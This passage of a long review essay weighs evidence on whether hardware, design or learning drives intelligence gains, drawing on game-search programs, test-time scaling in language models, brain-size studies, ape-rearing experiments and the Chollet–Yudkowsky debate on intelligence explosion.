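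Chess programs, however, normally use alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the decision. If the program considers the best moves first, pruning cuts the effective branching factor from 35 to roughly its square root, or about 6. The same million-fold increase then lets the program search nearly eight moves deeper. The better algorithm improves the search itself and also roughly doubles the depth gained from the extra hardware.

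One of Walsh's arguments against a singularity is that even exponential improvements in computers cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still. *Complexity no Bar to AI* objects that the mathematical results behind this argument usually concern the worst case and an exactly optimal answer, and people rarely need either in practice. A famous hard problem is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Researchers have nevertheless solved one case with 85,900 cities exactly, and by 2007 had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the best possible length. Walsh allows for shortcuts of this kind, but expects that some problems will be hard even to approximate well.

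Some games also limit how much a player can improve. Hutter gives the example of noughts and crosses, where perfect play is easy to find and a faster player cannot improve on it. Perfect play exists in chess too, but he thinks computing it by searching every line to the end is infeasible in our universe. Chess players can therefore keep getting closer to perfect play for a very long time.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

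The clearest case of a trained system performing better with more computation at run time comes from Go. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself. Its neural network evaluates a position, identifying promising moves and estimating who is winning. With the same weights, the program can either immediately play the move the network rates highest, or first use the network to explore thousands of possible continuations and then choose the move that looks best after that search.

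The researchers compared the versions by Elo rating, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Without search, the network was rated 3,055. AlphaGo Zero, which used the same trained network with five seconds of search per move, was rated 5,185. AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, was rated 3,144, and AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, was rated 3,739. Search therefore took the network from slightly below AlphaGo Fan to far above AlphaGo Lee.

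This is a quality gain by any ordinary standard. A player rated 3,055 would hardly ever beat one rated 5,185, and giving the network more time without a search procedure would make no difference, because it would produce the same move again. Hutter says more generally that extra computation leads to more intelligent decisions only if the decision algorithm uses it well. Many AI programs are anytime algorithms, which give a usable answer early and a better one if left to run. In well-defined search and planning problems, some of them converge on the best possible answer as they run longer. In more realistic problems, usually those that involve learning, Hutter says they tend to level off below it.

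Search works unusually well in Go because the program has the complete rules, so it can work out exactly what position follows from any move and who has won at the end. A scientist trying to think several experiments ahead has no such rules. AlphaGo Zero is also a poor example of hardware replacing learning, because its search relied on a network that had learned from millions of games which moves to suggest, and those suggestions kept it from wasting effort on thousands of bad moves.

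### Language models that reason for longer

A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, can also use more computation at run time. A model trained to reason writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its operators can let it write more steps or have it attempt the problem many times.

In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues tested whether a model does better when it reasons for longer. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, they added the word "Wait", and the model carried on, often checking what it had written. Its score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 50% to 57%, a gain of two questions out of 30. The score levelled off after about six extensions, and too many could send the model into repetitive loops.

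Reasoning for longer can even make a model less accurate, as Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues found on tasks they built for *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). In one kind of task, the model had to count a couple of fruits, but the question also included an irrelevant probability. Some models were more likely to be distracted by the probability when they reasoned for longer. The researchers chose the tasks to find such failures, so the results can't be used to estimate how common they are.

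Repeated attempts can help much more when there is a reliable way to recognize a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model try to repair real software faults. It fixed 15.9% of them in one attempt, and with 250 attempts it produced at least one correct repair for 56%. Software comes with tests, so a program can pick out the correct repair. Without an automatic check, the researchers had to choose among answers by majority vote or with a second model, and the gains levelled off after a few hundred attempts. Ord similarly doubts that even unlimited computation would be enough for current AI to succeed in fields where nobody has a clean way to rate its output.

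The flattening has yet to appear in a longer, more practical kind of task. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) had models attack simulated computer networks. Raising a model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, improved its results by up to 59%, with no plateau in that range. But a model attacking a network also sees how the network responds. A larger budget therefore gives it new information as well as more thinking, so it is no longer starved of observations, in Hutter's terms, as a model working on a fixed mathematics question would be.

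Better software around an unchanged model may also improve its performance. This software, called a *harness*, passes observations to the model, carries out its moves and manages what it can still refer to from earlier. Suppose a model plays unfamiliar games whose rules it has to work out by trial and error. It might score 60% with a simple harness and 90% with one that keeps better track of what it has already tried.

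Moving this model to a faster chip, with the same simple harness and step limit, would produce the same 60% sooner. Changing the software would add 30 percentage points with the same model. If the harness counts as part of the system's design, that would be a large gain from design, without further training or new hardware. Ord doubts that such gains would continue for long. He writes that an agent that repeatedly redesigned its own harness might improve somewhat, but seems very unlikely to take off while the model inside stays the same.

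### Does exponential hardware buy only linear gains?

In several of these results, each improvement takes several times as much computation as the last. Some critics think this pattern is general and rules out an intelligence explosion.

In a post updated in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, the computer scientist Ed Felten noted that the Elo ratings of the best chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than thirty years. Over the same period, computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms had grown exponentially. Felten concluded that exponential improvements in what goes into a chess program produce only linear improvements in how well it plays. If designing better machines is like chess in this respect, he argued, there would be no intelligence explosion.

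Thorstad extends the argument to other fields. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that computing power had grown exponentially but performance only linearly in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks few readers will believe. He invites defenders of the singularity to name a plausible measure that has grown exponentially instead.

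Ord replies that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a simpler quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the odds of one player beating another equal the ratio of their strengths. Every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten. A program whose rating rises in a straight line is therefore getting exponentially stronger, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better. Walsh, though a sceptic, had made the same point about intelligence in general, that exponential growth becomes linear on a logarithmic scale.

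The table shows the same improvement on three scales, for a player who starts equal in strength to a fixed opponent. The expected score counts a draw as half a win.

| Lead in Elo points | Expected score per game | Strength relative to opponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 |
| 600 | 97% | 32 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 |

The first column rises steadily, the second levels off, and the third grows explosively, though all three describe the same games. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence rises steadily towards a perfect score of 1. If its intelligence is instead measured as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, it goes to infinity. He finds the original scale more plausible, since a program that scores a thousandth higher is only slightly better.

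So the straight line on Felten's graph can't show whether progress was linear. But that doesn't mean adding hardware is an efficient way to improve performance. Suppose each doubling of computation adds 60 Elo points, which multiplies a player's strength by about 1.4. Strength then grows as the square root of computation. For strength to grow in proportion to computation, each doubling would have to add about 120 points. On these assumed figures, Thorstad would be right that performance grows more slowly than hardware, even on the scale most favourable to his opponents, but wrong that exponential hardware growth must give linear gains. The square root of an exponential is still an exponential, with twice the doubling time.

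Ord mentions another measure that has grown exponentially or perhaps faster, from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR estimates the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a system fails about half the time. Ord is cautious about this measure too, because it resembles the average time a machine runs before it breaks down and could go to infinity if a system merely became perfectly reliable at one kind of task. METR's figures also compare models with different training, so they are a poor guide to what better hardware does for one trained mind. The chess graph has the same defect, since programmers kept rewriting the programs as computers improved. AlphaGo Zero and the tests that extend one model's reasoning are better evidence on this question because the weights stay fixed.

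The value of an improvement depends on what it achieves. *Complexity no Bar to AI* compares the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358 in 2016, with Magnus Carlsen at his peak of 2,882. The difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, and the games were independent, it would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time. A business that consistently makes slightly better decisions than its rivals may gain in the same way. In other settings a large gain in speed achieves very little, as with the astronomers waiting for their telescope.

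Nobody has a comparable rating for designing better machines, the skill that matters most to Good's argument. Felten acknowledged that he could not know whether machine design behaves like chess, but he found that very plausible and thought the burden of proof lay with those who expected an intelligence explosion.

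## Brain size, brain design and upbringing in animals and people

Vinge and Yudkowsky expected a better-designed mind to achieve more than ours with similar experience. Comparisons among people and apes offer rough tests of that idea. People with different brains attend the same schools, a few apes have grown up in human homes, and some children with ordinary brains have spent their first years with very little to learn from. None of these comparisons fully separates the effects of brain and experience, but together they indicate limits on what either can do without the other.

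### Bigger brains among people

In 1991, Lee Willerman and colleagues scanned the brains of 40 college students and reported a correlation of up to 0.51 between brain volume and intelligence test scores. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance, or spread, in one quantity that is associated with the other. The square of 0.51 is 0.26, so brain size would account for about a quarter of the variance in test scores.

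The estimated correlation between brain size and intelligence fell as samples grew. In *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations*, Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues (2022) pooled 194 independent samples with more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 among healthy participants, or about 6% of the variance. Because the result depends on which studies one includes and how one combines them, they repeated the calculation in 432 reasonable ways and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. They also found that researchers were more likely to publish large correlations than small ones, and concluded that even 0.24 is probably a little high. Gilles Gignac and Timothy Bates had earlier argued for 0.40, on the grounds that only the best intelligence tests should count. When Pietschnig and colleagues applied similar rules to their larger collection of studies,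 they got 0.34.

Pooling can't fix problems that all the studies share, such as a failure to allow for height or social background. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, avoided some of these problems by analysing 13,608 adults from one British health study, the UK Biobank, under a plan registered in advance. After controlling for age, sex, height and genetic ancestry, they found an association of 0.19. The intelligence test was crude, with 13 questions in two minutes, and people's scores on different occasions correlated at only 0.60 to 0.69. Correcting for this unreliability raises the figure to about 0.25. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* reports 0.276 for 18,426 participants in the UK Biobank.

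The last column of the table shows how far above average we should expect someone to score if their brain is one standard deviation larger than average. (IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15 points.)

| Estimate | People | Correlation | Variance explained | Expected IQ lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willerman and colleagues | 40 | 0.51 | 26% | 7.7 points |
| Pietschnig and colleagues, healthy people | about 23,400 | 0.24 | 6% | 3.6 points |
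| Nave and colleagues | 13,608 | 0.19 | 4% | 2.9 points |
| *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* | 18,426 | 0.276 | 8% | 4.1 points |

(Nave and colleagues themselves give about 2%, because they count only what brain size adds once the controls have explained their share.)

Brain size might correlate with intelligence without contributing to it. For example, well-off parents might have children with larger brains and also send them to better schools. Comparing siblings removes much of this problem, since they usually share a home. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability* reports a correlation of essentially zero within 36 pairs of siblings, but such a small sample could easily miss a weak effect. Lee and Morris (2025) review later, larger studies in which the sibling with the bigger brain tended to have the higher IQ. They also describe a genetic test. If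 brain size raises intelligence, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should generally raise intelligence too, but variants that raise intelligence could do so in other ways. All 24 of the variants most clearly linked to brain volume had effects on IQ in the same direction, but only 62% of the 243 variants most clearly linked to IQ had matching effects on brain volume.

Lee and Morris conclude that the link is probably causal, though they note that the pattern weakens when researchers add more variants. They suspect that brain volume stands in for something else, perhaps the number of neurons in certain regions. Intelligence may also affect brain volume. *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence* uses a related genetic method and finds that a larger cortical surface raises intelligence and that higher intelligence enlarges the surface, possibly because brains change with use.

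A larger brain probably helps a little, even among siblings who had much the same lessons. This is the closest we have to direct human evidence for the same-data reading. But we can infer little from the share of variance about the effect of a much larger change, because human brains do not differ much in size. Nave and colleagues found that each extra 100 cubic centimetres of brain was associated with a test score 0.14 standard deviations higher, or about two IQ points. If that trend continued indefinitely, doubling an average brain of 1,350 cubic centimetres would add about 28 points. They warn, though, that the relationship seems to weaken or vanish at the extremes.

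*Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules* (Herculano-Houzel and Kaas, 2011) puts the brains of gorillas and orangutans at about a third the size of ours. From that difference, the same calculation would give a gorilla an IQ of about 81, only 19 points below the average person. The real gap is far larger, so the trend among people can't explain the difference between people and apes.

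Design presumably matters too, but researchers have had trouble measuring it. Men have considerably larger brains than women on average, yet the sexes differ little or not at all in mean intelligence. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* suggests that other features of structure and connectivity compensate for size. One candidate is the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, but Lewis, Imani and Tohka (2024), in *Intelligence and cortical morphometry*, found that adding it to brain volume did not reliably improve predictions of IQ.

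### Counting neurons across species

Brain volume is a poor guide across species because some animals pack their neurons much more tightly than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues developed a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into a uniform suspension and counting the cell nuclei in small samples. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, the average person has about 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cortex.

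African elephants have more neurons than we do. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion in a brain about three times as large as ours. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, which leaves only about 6 billion for everything else. If intelligence depended only on raw processing hardware, elephants should be more intelligent than us, so the arrangement of neurons in the brain evidently matters a great deal too.

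People have more neurons than any other primate. When Herculano-Houzel presented *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* (2016), she gave the number of cortical neurons as 16 billion for people, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and 6 to 7 billion for chimpanzees. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* reports that the whole human brain has about three times as many neurons as a gorilla's or orangutan's.

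Herculano-Houzel sees the human brain as an ordinary primate brain scaled up. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the human brain has the mass, the volumes of grey and white matter, and the ratio of cortical to other neurons expected of a primate with that many neurons. Gabi, Neves and colleagues found that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, holds about 8% of cortical neurons in both humans and other primates, although many people have supposed that human evolution specially enlarged it.

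Two findings weaken the support this appears to give to the idea that more hardware of the same design is enough. First, Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human figure. They used a different counting method, and the number remains open to dispute, but pilot whales are not obviously more intelligent than people. Second, neuron counts vary widely among people. *The uniqueness of the human brain* describes three studies in which the highest cortical count was about twice the lowest, or more. In one of them, the lowest was 7.2 billion, which is close to the chimpanzee average. Some of that spread may be measurement error. Even so, nearly every person learns to talk and no chimpanzee does, so the count alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Two brains could also follow the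 same scaling rules and still be wired differently in ways that a count of nuclei from dissolved tissue cannot reveal.

### Apes in human homes

In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began testing whether an ape raised like a child would develop like one. They took a seven-month-old chimpanzee called Gua into their home and raised her beside their ten-month-old son, Donald. They dressed, fed and played with the two in the same way and tested them constantly. In *The Ape and the Child* (1933), they reported that Gua was ahead at first. She was stronger and more agile, and she responded to spoken requests better than Donald did. He gradually overtook her at understanding speech, and she never began to speak. Donald picked up some of Gua's calls. The Kelloggs ended the experiment after nine months.

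Nine months might have been too short, but Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki from soon after her birth in 1947 until she died at about seven. In her first few years she did about as well as children of her age on many tasks that didn't need language. But after long training, in which the Hayeses shaped her lips with their fingers, she could say only about four words, including "mama", "papa" and "cup", in a hoarse whisper.

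Viki may have failed partly because a chimpanzee's vocal equipment is badly suited to speech. Apes did better when later researchers tried sign language and keyboards with symbols. Washoe, a chimpanzee trained by Allen and Beatrix Gardner, learned about 130 signs. The bonobo Kanzi picked up symbols as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his adoptive mother. In 1993, Sue Savage-Rumbaugh and colleagues reported that he had responded correctly to 72% of 660 spoken requests, many of them odd enough that he was unlikely to have heard them before. A two-year-old girl managed 66%. So a human upbringing can bring out abilities in an ape that nobody sees in the wild. But unlike the girl, Kanzi did not go on to use complex sentences.

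Gua, a chimpanzee, and Donald, a child, had childhoods about as similar as anyone could arrange, yet Donald was very soon learning much more from his. Their brains must have differed in a way that mattered, which is hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence comes almost entirely from experience. The experiments don't show whether the important difference was the number of neurons, the architecture, the learning algorithm or the priors, since a chimpanzee differs from a child in all of them.

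### Children with too little to learn from

After Romania's communist government fell in December 1989, British families adopted children from the country's state institutions. Many of the children had been malnourished and had spent most of their time in cots, with few toys and hardly anyone talking to them. In the English and Romanian Adoptees study, Michael Rutter and colleagues followed 165 children from Romania, most of them from institutions, and compared them with 52 children adopted within Britain as young babies.

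At age 11, the Romanian children who arrived before they were six months old had an average IQ of about 100, close to that of the British adoptees. Those who arrived later averaged about 85, after at least seven years in ordinary and often prosperous homes. Some of the worst affected caught up slowly. In 2017, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported that by early adulthood low IQs were no longer more common among the late arrivals than among the British adoptees, though many of the late arrivals still had other difficulties.

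Children who left early may have been different from those who stayed. A study in Bucharest addressed this by randomly assigning 136 institutionalized children to foster care or to remain where they were. Charles Nelson and colleagues reported in 2007 that, at four and a half, the foster children averaged 81 on an IQ test, compared with 73 for those who stayed and 109 for children who had never lived in an institution. Moving to a family therefore helped, but the foster children were still far behind children who had never been institutionalized.

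A normal human brain, then, needs a reasonable amount of care and stimulation to develop normal abilities. Nuria Mackes and colleagues scanned 67 of the Romanian adoptees as young adults, along with 21 British adoptees. They reported in 2020 that the Romanian group's brains were 8.6% smaller on average, and that brains tended to be smaller the longer the adoptee had spent in an institution. Training data doesn't change a computer's chips, but in people, part of what looks like a difference in hardware may be the result of experience. This is another reason to be careful with the correlations between brain size and IQ.

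### Schooling and rising test scores

Studies of deprivation don't show whether children who already have the essentials would gain from having more. *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), a meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob of 42 data sets with more than 600,000 people, found that an extra year of schooling raised IQ by about 3.4 points on average, and by about one to five points depending on the method. More intelligent children tend to stay at school longer, so the meta-analysis included only studies designed to account for this. Some compared people with different amounts of schooling who had scored the same at an earlier age. Others used changes in the law that forced a whole cohort to stay at school longer, or compared children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school.

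By this estimate, one year of school raises a test score about as much as having a brain one standard deviation larger than average. The comparison slightly favors schooling, since nobody knows whether the gains from successive school years add up.

Average IQ scores have also risen over time, a pattern known as the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn, who documented it in many countries in the 1980s. In 2015, Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found a gain of about 2.8 IQ points a decade on full tests. At that rate, a person who scored 100 in 1910 would score about 72 against the standards of 2010. Genes can't have changed nearly fast enough to explain this. Part of the gain could still come from a change in hardware, as the psychologist Richard Lynn argued, because better nutrition might have produced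 better-developed brains.

Everybody's IQ score can rise together when the environment improves, even though IQ is highly heritable. *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long* gives heritability estimates of 50 to 80%, but heritability measures how far genes account for the differences between people within one population. Genes can also act through experience. A child who finds reading easy may read more, and so get better at it.

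It is less clear that the people who scored higher had become more intelligent. Flynn doubted it in 1987, because the scores implied that countries such as the Netherlands should have been full of geniuses, and nobody had noticed any sign of this. He later argued that people had learned from modern life to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases, which earns marks on the tests. For example, when asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, a test-taker gets full marks for saying that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 who knew plenty about both animals might well have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits, because that seemed more interesting than the fact that both are mammals.

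Ritchie, Bates and Ian Deary found something similar for schooling in 2015. They studied 1,091 Scots who had taken an intelligence test at 11 and a range of tests at about 70. Extra education seemed to have improved particular skills directly, rather than by raising the general ability that all the tests share. This fits Chollet's distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it. Someone who practised abstract puzzles at school brings more experience to new ones, but may be no quicker to learn anything else. But a habit of abstract reasoning is useful well outside tests, and many people would call it part of intelligence. Anyone who excludes it should be equally wary of treating small differences in IQ as evidence for the value of big brains.

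### Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky bases the argument for better designs on the several million years in which our ancestors became human, so it doesn't have to rely on differences between people, who all have much the same kind of brain. His argument has roughly five steps.

1. Hominid brains grew about fourfold.
2. Brains are expensive to run and make birth dangerous, so natural selection enlarges them only while an additional bit of brain is worth its cost. Since brains kept growing, the benefit of an additional bit must have been rising.
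3. The likeliest reason is that the brain's algorithms were improving, which made each extra neuron more useful. Better algorithms, more than size, did most of the work.
4. The improvements did not become drastically harder to find. As Yudkowsky puts it, going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.
5. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or rewrite the algorithms in them. An AI could, so it should improve much faster than human civilization has.

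To see the reasoning in the second step, suppose that a brain's design is fixed and each additional neuron is a little less useful than the one before. Brains will grow until the benefit of another neuron equals the burden of supporting it. If they start growing again, either neurons have become more useful or that burden has fallen. Yudkowsky infers that neurons became more useful, but the burden may well have fallen. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that our ancestors overcame an energy limit that still constrains other primates, and Herculano-Houzel has argued elsewhere that they did it by cooking their food. If so, growth in brain size is weaker evidence for better algorithms than Yudkowsky thinks.

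Even if neurons did become more useful, they became more useful for leaving descendants. Someone slightly better than the neighbours at forming alliances may have many more children, and the neighbours' descendants then need larger brains just to keep up. Brains could grow this way for a long time without a proportionate gain in the ability to solve engineering problems.

The claim that returns did not collapse is more secure, at least for the range between apes and people. Critics who think every further gain in intelligence must be prohibitively difficult have to explain why the gains in this range weren't. This evidence is subject to a selection effect, which Yudkowsky also discusses. Only a lineage whose intelligence kept improving would produce anyone to ask the question, so our history could be unusually lucky.

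Evolution also never selected for brain design separately from upbringing. If *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago and a generation lasted 25 years, some 80,000 generations of children had to grow up and learn from their elders before modern humans evolved. The evolutionary record is therefore evidence about better brain designs combined with learning, and doesn't support the claim that better design would be enough without learning. It also doesn't show how long each improved AI would have to train before it could design the next.

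### What people get from one another

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich instead attributes the human lead to people being good at learning from others, which lets each generation start with what earlier ones discovered and add a little. He calls the result cumulative culture, and argues that people are not especially impressive when they have to work things out on their own.

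In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of food in the Australian interior, where Aboriginal people had lived for thousands of years. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate regularly. Henrich thinks they failed to copy the whole preparation method, which removes a substance that destroys vitamin B1. They starved even though they had large human brains, a strong reason to think hard and enough nardoo to fill their stomachs.

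In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. In tests involving space, quantity and cause, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right. In social tests, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze, the children got about 74% right and the apes about a third. This suggests that human brains start out with an advantage mainly in learning from others, and that the rest of our lead develops later. But human brains take twenty years to mature, and they might have other advantages that don't show at the age of two.

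The AI researcher Quintin Pope applied a version of this idea to AI in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Once our ancestors could pass on a large part of what they had learned, knowledge accumulated at a speed that didn't depend on the pace of genetic change. Pope argues that this gain can happen only once and that it explains the sharp rise in human abilities. AI developers already use training data to pass on what people and earlier systems have learned, so he expects no similar jump when AI systems become more capable.

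If Pope is right, the history of our species is a poor model for an intelligence explosion driven by design. But he may be too quick to treat culture and brain design as competing explanations. Gua and Viki lived among people and could learn very little of their culture. Something had to change in the brain before culture could have much effect. Henrich agrees that the two evolved together. Once there was useful knowledge to copy, people whose brains were better at copying had more surviving children. In that case, neurons may have become more valuable, as Yudkowsky thinks they did, because there was more to learn.

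A small improvement in design could therefore have enormous consequences if it gives a mind access to a large store of existing knowledge, but it would do much less for a mind that already has access. Present AI systems have already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so the next improvement in design is unlikely to produce a gain like the one our ancestors made when they first began to learn from one another. It might still enable a system to discover much more than it was taught.

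### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet brought several of these strands together in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), two years before he proposed his measure of intelligence. He argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing and a civilization. Improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as a factory won't produce more if the only thing that speeds up is the conveyor belt. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

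Chollet began by claiming that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He based this partly on the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns performance averaged over every conceivable problem, and partly on the observation that every known intelligent system is specialized. He suggested that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head. Yudkowsky accepted that the part of the brain that controls movement might never adapt. But he expected that people could learn to steer a robot octopus from a console, as they have learned to steer cars and aeroplanes. People have also walked on the Moon, which evolution did nothing to prepare them for. The octopus example shows that human intelligence has limits, but a mind can be far from perfectly general and still be much more general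 than ours.

Chollet also wrote that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and cannot acquire it later. The evidence from such cases is poor, since nobody knows what the children were like beforehand. The Romanian studies are much better and support a milder version of his claim. Yudkowsky compared the need for culture with the visual cortex, which doesn't develop properly in the dark. A species that always grows up in daylight doesn't need genes for developing without light. Similarly, children always grow up among people, so we can't infer from their dependence on upbringing how much information it supplies, or whether an engineer could provide that information by another route. This is a fair point about what designers might achieve, but it isn't evidence that they can achieve it. The home-raised apes don't provide that evidence either, since they show only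 that upbringing is insufficient.

Chollet also argued that if the brain were what mattered most, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and mostly they don't. Yudkowsky replied that Einstein's brain was not 100 times as large as other people's or 10,000 times as fast. Human brains differ so little in design, he argued, that the best of them don't show where the limit is, just as the cleverest chimpanzee wouldn't have shown whether an ape's relatives could reach the Moon. The correlation between brain size and IQ is weak and predicts nothing sensible about gorillas, and both facts fit this reply well. But Chollet's observation is evidence against expecting much from a mind only slightly better than the best human one.

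His main argument was that our problem-solving ability is mostly in our tools, books and institutions. A person of great potential born 10,000 years ago would have had little chance to use it, and he believed that our environment, not our brains, still limits us. He reasoned that since no individual can build an AI more intelligent than a person, no single AI will build one more intelligent than itself, and that civilization has to do it. Yudkowsky asked whether AI research would take as long if the researchers thought a thousand times faster. He guessed that, even with delays from waiting for computers, it might go about 50 times as fast.

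His favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero. People had accumulated knowledge of Go over many centuries, and no individual could have reinvented it and then beaten the masters. AlphaGo Zero surpassed that knowledge in three days by playing against itself. He saw no strong reason why a more general system could not do the same for scientific reasoning, because human civilization had also learned without outside help.

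AlphaGo Zero shows that one system can surpass what a whole culture has accumulated. But it could learn without human games because a computer that knows the rules of Go can generate as many games as it needs. People learned about the world over thousands of years, by planting crops that sometimes failed and sailing ships that sometimes sank. An AI that learned about the world in the same way would also have to wait for the results.

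Chollet concluded that civilization already improves itself recursively and that its progress is roughly linear. He pointed out that physics did not advance much faster between 1950 and 2000 than in the previous half-century. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky rejected the general claim, citing the growth of the world economy, which has been exponential or faster. He broadly agreed with Chollet about recent science, but blamed bureaucracy, which he thought a single well-organized agent would avoid.

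Chollet and Yudkowsky agreed that a mind needs some experience to go from general expectations to a particular skill, but they disagreed about how much. Yudkowsky objected that Chollet had shown only that a mind needs some, and had then written as if it needed a great deal. He said an AI in an octopus's body might take three days to learn to use it, and he could not see why that would matter. Neither man estimated how much experience a better-designed mind would need, and Yudkowsky's figure of three days was the time AlphaGo Zero had taken to learn Go.

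## How much intelligence can be built in before any learning

Many animals seem to need hardly any experience to act competently. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, points out that spiders are born ready to hunt, colts can walk within hours of birth, and squirrels can jump from tree to tree within months. *Complex computation from developmental priors* mentions turtles, which head for the sea as soon as they hatch. These animals are the closest natural examples of the no-learning reading, in which ability comes from design and the individual learns nothing.

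### Born knowing how

A young animal may show a skill early because it learns very fast. To rule this out, researchers have to change what the animal experiences and see whether its behaviour changes. Closely related species of deer mice, for example, dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity. Zador describes experiments in which mothers of one species raised the young of another, and the young still dug burrows like those of their biological parents.

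Fruit flies provide similar evidence. According to *Neuronal parts list and wiring diagram for a visual system*, the wiring of the fly's optic lobe closely resembles a *convolutional network*, an artificial network that applies the same small detectors to every part of an image. The fly doesn't seem to learn this wiring by looking at things, since flies reared in darkness showed only subtle changes in how they behaved once they could see. Spontaneous brain activity before the fly emerges may help arrange the connections, but it can't carry information about the outside world.

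Zador thought that much of the learning behind a child's abilities had happened before the child was born, over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. He was arguing against the idea, common among AI researchers, that young animals must have a learning algorithm far better than any that researchers had designed. One system for answering questions about pictures had trained on more than ten million labelled examples, and a child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many. Some researchers concluded that children must learn mostly from unlabelled experience, by a method nobody had yet discovered.

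He describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, an animal learns during its lifetime. In the outer loop, animals with more useful innate behaviour leave more offspring, so regularities in the environment gradually shape the genome. If two species end up equally capable, but one is at 98% of its adult performance at birth and the other at 50%, the first should outcompete the second, because more of its young survive their first month. A species can evolve a tendency to look for trees, but it can't evolve to know where this year's fruit is, so each animal has to learn where the groves are.

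Most of what animals do probably needs both built-in structure and learning. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so their brains must be ready to make one, but what goes on the map depends on where they are.

### What a genome has room for

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the genome can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Zador puts the brain at about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons and 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the connections between neurons. To pick out one neuron among 10<sup>11</sup> takes about 37 bits (log<sub>2</sub> 10<sup>11</sup> ≈ 36.5), so a list of where every connection goes would take

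$$10^{14} \times 37 = 3.7 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

Specifying every synapse in the brain would take about 600,000 times as much information as the genome can hold. Even at one bit per synapse, the genome would be about 17,000 times too small, and it also has to specify the rest of the body.

For a very small brain, by contrast, the genome has room to specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which connects to which would have about 91,000 entries. Its genome can hold some 200 million bits, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring.

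Kurzweil noticed the same mismatch in people and attributed the difference to learning. That doesn't follow, because a short rule can produce a very large structure. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size. The mismatch shows only that the genome must contain rules for building a brain rather than a list of its connections. It doesn't show how much ability such rules can supply.

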